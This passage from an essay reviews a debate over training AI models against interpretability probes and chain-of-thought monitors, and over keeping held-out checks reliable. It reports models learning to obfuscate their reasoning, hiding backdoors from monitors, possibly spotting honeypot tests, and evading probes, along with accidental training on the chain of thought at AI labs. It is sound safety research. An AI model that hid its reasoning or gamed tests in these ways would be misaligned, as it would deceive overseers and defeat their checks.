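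Nanda first argues, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, that all training puts pressure on some proxy for what developers want. By current convention, applying this pressure to behaviour is fine and applying it to the chain of thought is bad, while hardly anyone applies it to activations. He sees no fundamental reason to forbid training on activations. Using them might even make some things easier to specify, such as whether a model acted well for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching.

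Unlike the first, Nanda's second argument answers Schoen's objection, which would apply even if activations were an excellent training target. He replied that interpretability is a collection of tools, which may not all fail together. If training ruins linear probes, nonlinear probes may still work. If it ruins all probes, activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) may still work. Probes for other concepts may survive too. Nanda concedes that everything may be very fragile, but he doesn't want researchers to abandon a promising method because of untested assumptions.

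He also doubts that developers would lose much by training on activations. He writes that nobody has a lie detector he trusts, and he regards the interpretability results in Anthropic's published safety assessments as experimental. In his view, activations have so far proved important only for detecting misuse. But this argument also weakens the case for training on them. If a harm probe is too unreliable for a single check of a finished model, a developer has to explain why it is reliable enough to use thousands of times during training, when errors do more damage.

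They also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Schoen expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it teaches models to hide things, which he calls an inverted burden of proof. His main example is training on the chain of thought, which he says Anthropic originally did. He says OpenAI had to write a whole paper to establish that such training leads to hiding. He adds that OpenAI still uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model on written reasoning about safety rules, without showing that this method avoids the problem. He fears a method that seems to solve reward hacking by training against an internal detector, when nobody has a separate detector they can trust.

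Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily do the experiments, but he doesn't think showing that a model had learned to hide something would be enough. Critics would also have to show either that the method had failed and merely broken the evaluations, or that the tools it damaged were important. Schoen seems to be right that this standard can't be met without a held-out measure, because showing that a method has merely broken the evaluations requires an evaluation it hasn't broken.

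### Kokotajlo's rule and correlated proxies

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, took a position between the two in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* He agrees with Nanda that good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour in the high-stakes situations that matter. He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought. But he says developers must keep some test that reveals what the model is really thinking, and must not train on that test or "anything remotely similar to it". He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate, and would prefer to have several such tests.

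His rule permits training on a harm probe as long as a good measure of a different kind is kept out of training. It is hard to decide which measures are similar. Two measures can be correlated because they miss the same cases, or because training against one also damages the other.

Shared training data can easily produce the first kind of correlation. Suppose contractors label 2,000 texts, marking dangerous medical advice as harmful but overlooking ruinous financial advice. The developer trains one probe on layer 12 and another on layer 20. It uses the first to train the model and keeps the second for the test. Each probe catches 95% of the medical harm and 5% of the financial harm, and their random errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 answers from the original model, 80 contain medical harm and 20 contain financial harm. Training then substitutes a harmless answer for each one the first probe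 flags.

| | Harmful answers | Flagged by the training probe | Flagged by the held-out probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 100 | 77 | 77 |
| after training | 23 | 0 | 5 |

The held-out probe indicates that harm has fallen by 94%, but the actual fall is 77%, and most of the remaining harm is financial. Although this probe reads a different layer and played no part in training, it still misses the kind of harm that the contractors missed. A probe trained on complaints to a financial regulator would probably have flagged most of the remaining bad advice.

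*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* treats correlation between measures as a matter of degree and suggests training on some diverse measures while reserving others. It cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and argued that the backdoors were harmless when the monitor also read its reasoning. Reasoning no longer helped it succeed when it faced both monitors at once. Diverse measures may therefore be hard to evade together, but a developer who trains on all of them has none left to check whether the model has evaded them.

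The essay's author also points out a drawback of Kokotajlo's rule. If developers never train on anything that resembles a high-stakes situation, the model may behave badly when it meets one. Parents don't usually leave some lessons untaught to test whether the child generalizes from the others. The author admits this analogy is imperfect. Parents also get to watch a child for many years before the child can do much damage.

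### What each kind of check can miss

The easiest check is a probe trained on other data, preferably with different labellers and at another layer. It can still fail because every probe reads the same network. It can also fail when nobody has trained against it. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that general deception probes lost most of their accuracy during ordinary reinforcement learning on code, with no probe in the reward. The models had apparently come to represent a kind of cheating as honest. A developer should therefore test a held-out probe on known cases from the trained model before treating a low reading as reassuring.

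Fitting a new probe after training avoids this problem, because the new probe can find a representation that has moved, as Wehner and Fritz's retrained toxicity probes did. But someone has to label the new model's answers, and a labeller can't mark a harm that isn't visible in the text. The new probe, like any probe, also can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

New situations test behaviour directly, but it is hard to make them new enough. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to testing a network trained to recognize forks. Showing it familiar forks from new angles barely counts as a new situation. Showing it a new fork of a similar design from familiar angles goes slightly further from the training data, and the essay says that most evaluations go about this far. For a model trained to notice harm, the equivalent might be a new story about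 a bullied classmate, when the developer needs to know what the model does while managing a company's payroll.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows how much a test's distance from the training data can matter. OpenAI trained models on either aligned or misaligned documents during midtraining, a stage between general training on text and training as an assistant. The choice of documents affected how aligned the models were on tests close to the training data. In ordinary chats, the two kinds of model were similarly aligned, and both were somewhat more aligned than a model that skipped midtraining. In tasks where the model acts as an agent, neither kind of document made a detectable difference. A developer who used only tests close to the training data would have thought that the aligned documents worked.

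In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a more encouraging result. They had AI systems propose training methods and data to improve several safety benchmarks at once without reducing general ability. Across ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, the best methods also improved results on a held-out benchmark. This is good evidence that the methods did not simply overfit to the chosen benchmarks. The more the held-out benchmark differs from the others, the stronger the evidence that the improvements extend to unfamiliar situations.

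A model may also recognize behavioural tests. Developers sometimes use honeypots, scenarios in which a model has an apparently unobserved chance to misbehave. If they train the model on honeypots or superficially similar examples, it may learn to spot tests and behave well only during them.

Other tools, such as the J-lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, read activations in ways that may not share a probe's faults. A commenter on the debate suggested that a developer who had trained on the chain of thought could still use the J-lens, and that the real problem would be training on every reliable tool in turn. That is a reasonable application of Kokotajlo's rule, but the J-lens is a weaker check for someone who trains on activations, because it reads the same activations that training has changed. Nanda says he doesn't know whether training against a probe would break activation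 oracles, and the same question applies to the J-lens. Even with a better readout, a person still needs a standard for deciding whether a reading shows the right response to harm.

Activations have one advantage over the chain of thought as a training target, because a developer who trains on one probe can hold back others from different layers and datasets to check the result. If training on the chain of thought moves some reasoning out of the text and into the activations, no monitor that reads only the text will find it. Anyone can read a chain of thought without building a tool first, so making it unreliable also does more damage to human oversight.

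### Retraining a probe during training

Some of these checks stop working if the developer uses them during training. Nanda is fairly relaxed about training against a frozen probe, because he expects a new probe fitted afterwards would probably work. He worries more about replacing the probe every 100 steps or so, although he thinks this would make the training more effective. Each new probe detects the representation wherever it has moved, so training pushes the model toward representations that no probe can easily read.

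One reader objected that Nanda had given no argument for treating the two cases differently. The reader said that a model trained against a probe may improve as intended, move its representation to where a new probe can find it, or become unreadable by moving the representation to where no such probe can find it. Suppose the chances of these results are 50%, 45% and 5%. If the developer keeps the probe frozen, fits a new one at the end and discards the 45% of models that it catches, about 9% of the remaining models (5 of every 55) are unreadable. If the developer instead refits the probe each time the model evades it, and the chances stay the same, about 9% of models still end up unreadable, though none are discarded.

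Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more optimization pressure on "the property of being probeable" and would eventually make probing impossible. In effect, he expects the 5% to grow. If it doubled with each refit, up to a limit of 50%, while the chance of real improvement stayed the same, about 16% of models would end up unreadable. Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to how often models ended up honest. This finding is about the models' behaviour and doesn't address Nanda's concern about whether anyone can still read them.

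Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning could be worse than passing a gradient through the probe, because a gradient would mostly teach the model to evade that one probe, while reinforcement learning might teach it to evade probes in general. Someone replied that many reward models are essentially linear probes on a network's last layer, and that years of using them don't seem to have ruined interpretability. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model usually reads its own activations, not those of the model being trained.

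### Keeping signals out of training in practice

Developers have the most experience with keeping the chain of thought out of training. In 2025 OpenAI found that training on the chain of thought could make a model hide its intent. It recommended against putting strong optimization pressure on the chains of thought of its most capable kind of model. Mowshowitz quotes this recommendation in *The Most Forbidden Technique* and argues that even very slight pressure is too much.

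Following such a policy has proved difficult. In 2026 OpenAI reported that it had accidentally shown the chain of thought to automated graders during some of its reinforcement learning, including for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. As evidence that this had done little harm, OpenAI reported that it had no easily measured effect on the rewards the graders gave, and that a score for how well monitors can read the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the mistake and got a similar score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls this moderately strong evidence, since it rules out a huge and easily measured effect, though smaller effects are harder to exclude.

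Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic more than once put training pressure on its models' chain of thought, which it had meant to hold out. The article warns that developers can easily make this kind of mistake, and that their evaluations may then badly mislead them. Besides a list of reserved measures, developers therefore need records of what each grader saw and whether any training examples resembled the tests.

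Following the rule perfectly might still not protect the reserved signal. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, shows that a model can learn to write a chain of thought that hides its bad behaviour, even when the monitor is applied only to the final output. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Later words also depend on earlier ones, so if safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer reinforces the reasoning. The paper proposes a mitigation for each cause. Training on outputs could spoil a held-out harm probe in a similar way.

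Whether the reward conflicts with the reserved signal may matter more than whether a grader sees the signal. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues, who divided rewards into one part for the output and another for the chain of thought. Monitors became less useful when the two parts conflicted, but not when they were independent. By analogy, penalizing signs of manipulation in the support chatbot's activations is riskier if the chatbot is rewarded for longer conversations than if it is rewarded for solving the customer's problem.

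Nanda doubts that leading AI companies will train on activations soon, because it would complicate their carefully optimized training systems. One commenter disagreed, estimating that the changes would take a few days. Goodfire, the company most openly working on such methods, criticizes current practice in its plan for intentional design as expensive guesswork, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the training and try again. A critic replied that this slow loop is one of the best assurances that nobody has optimized a model's internals to look good. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, said he would endorse using these techniques in a risky setting, such as training a leading model, only if someone found a strong way to separate training from testing.
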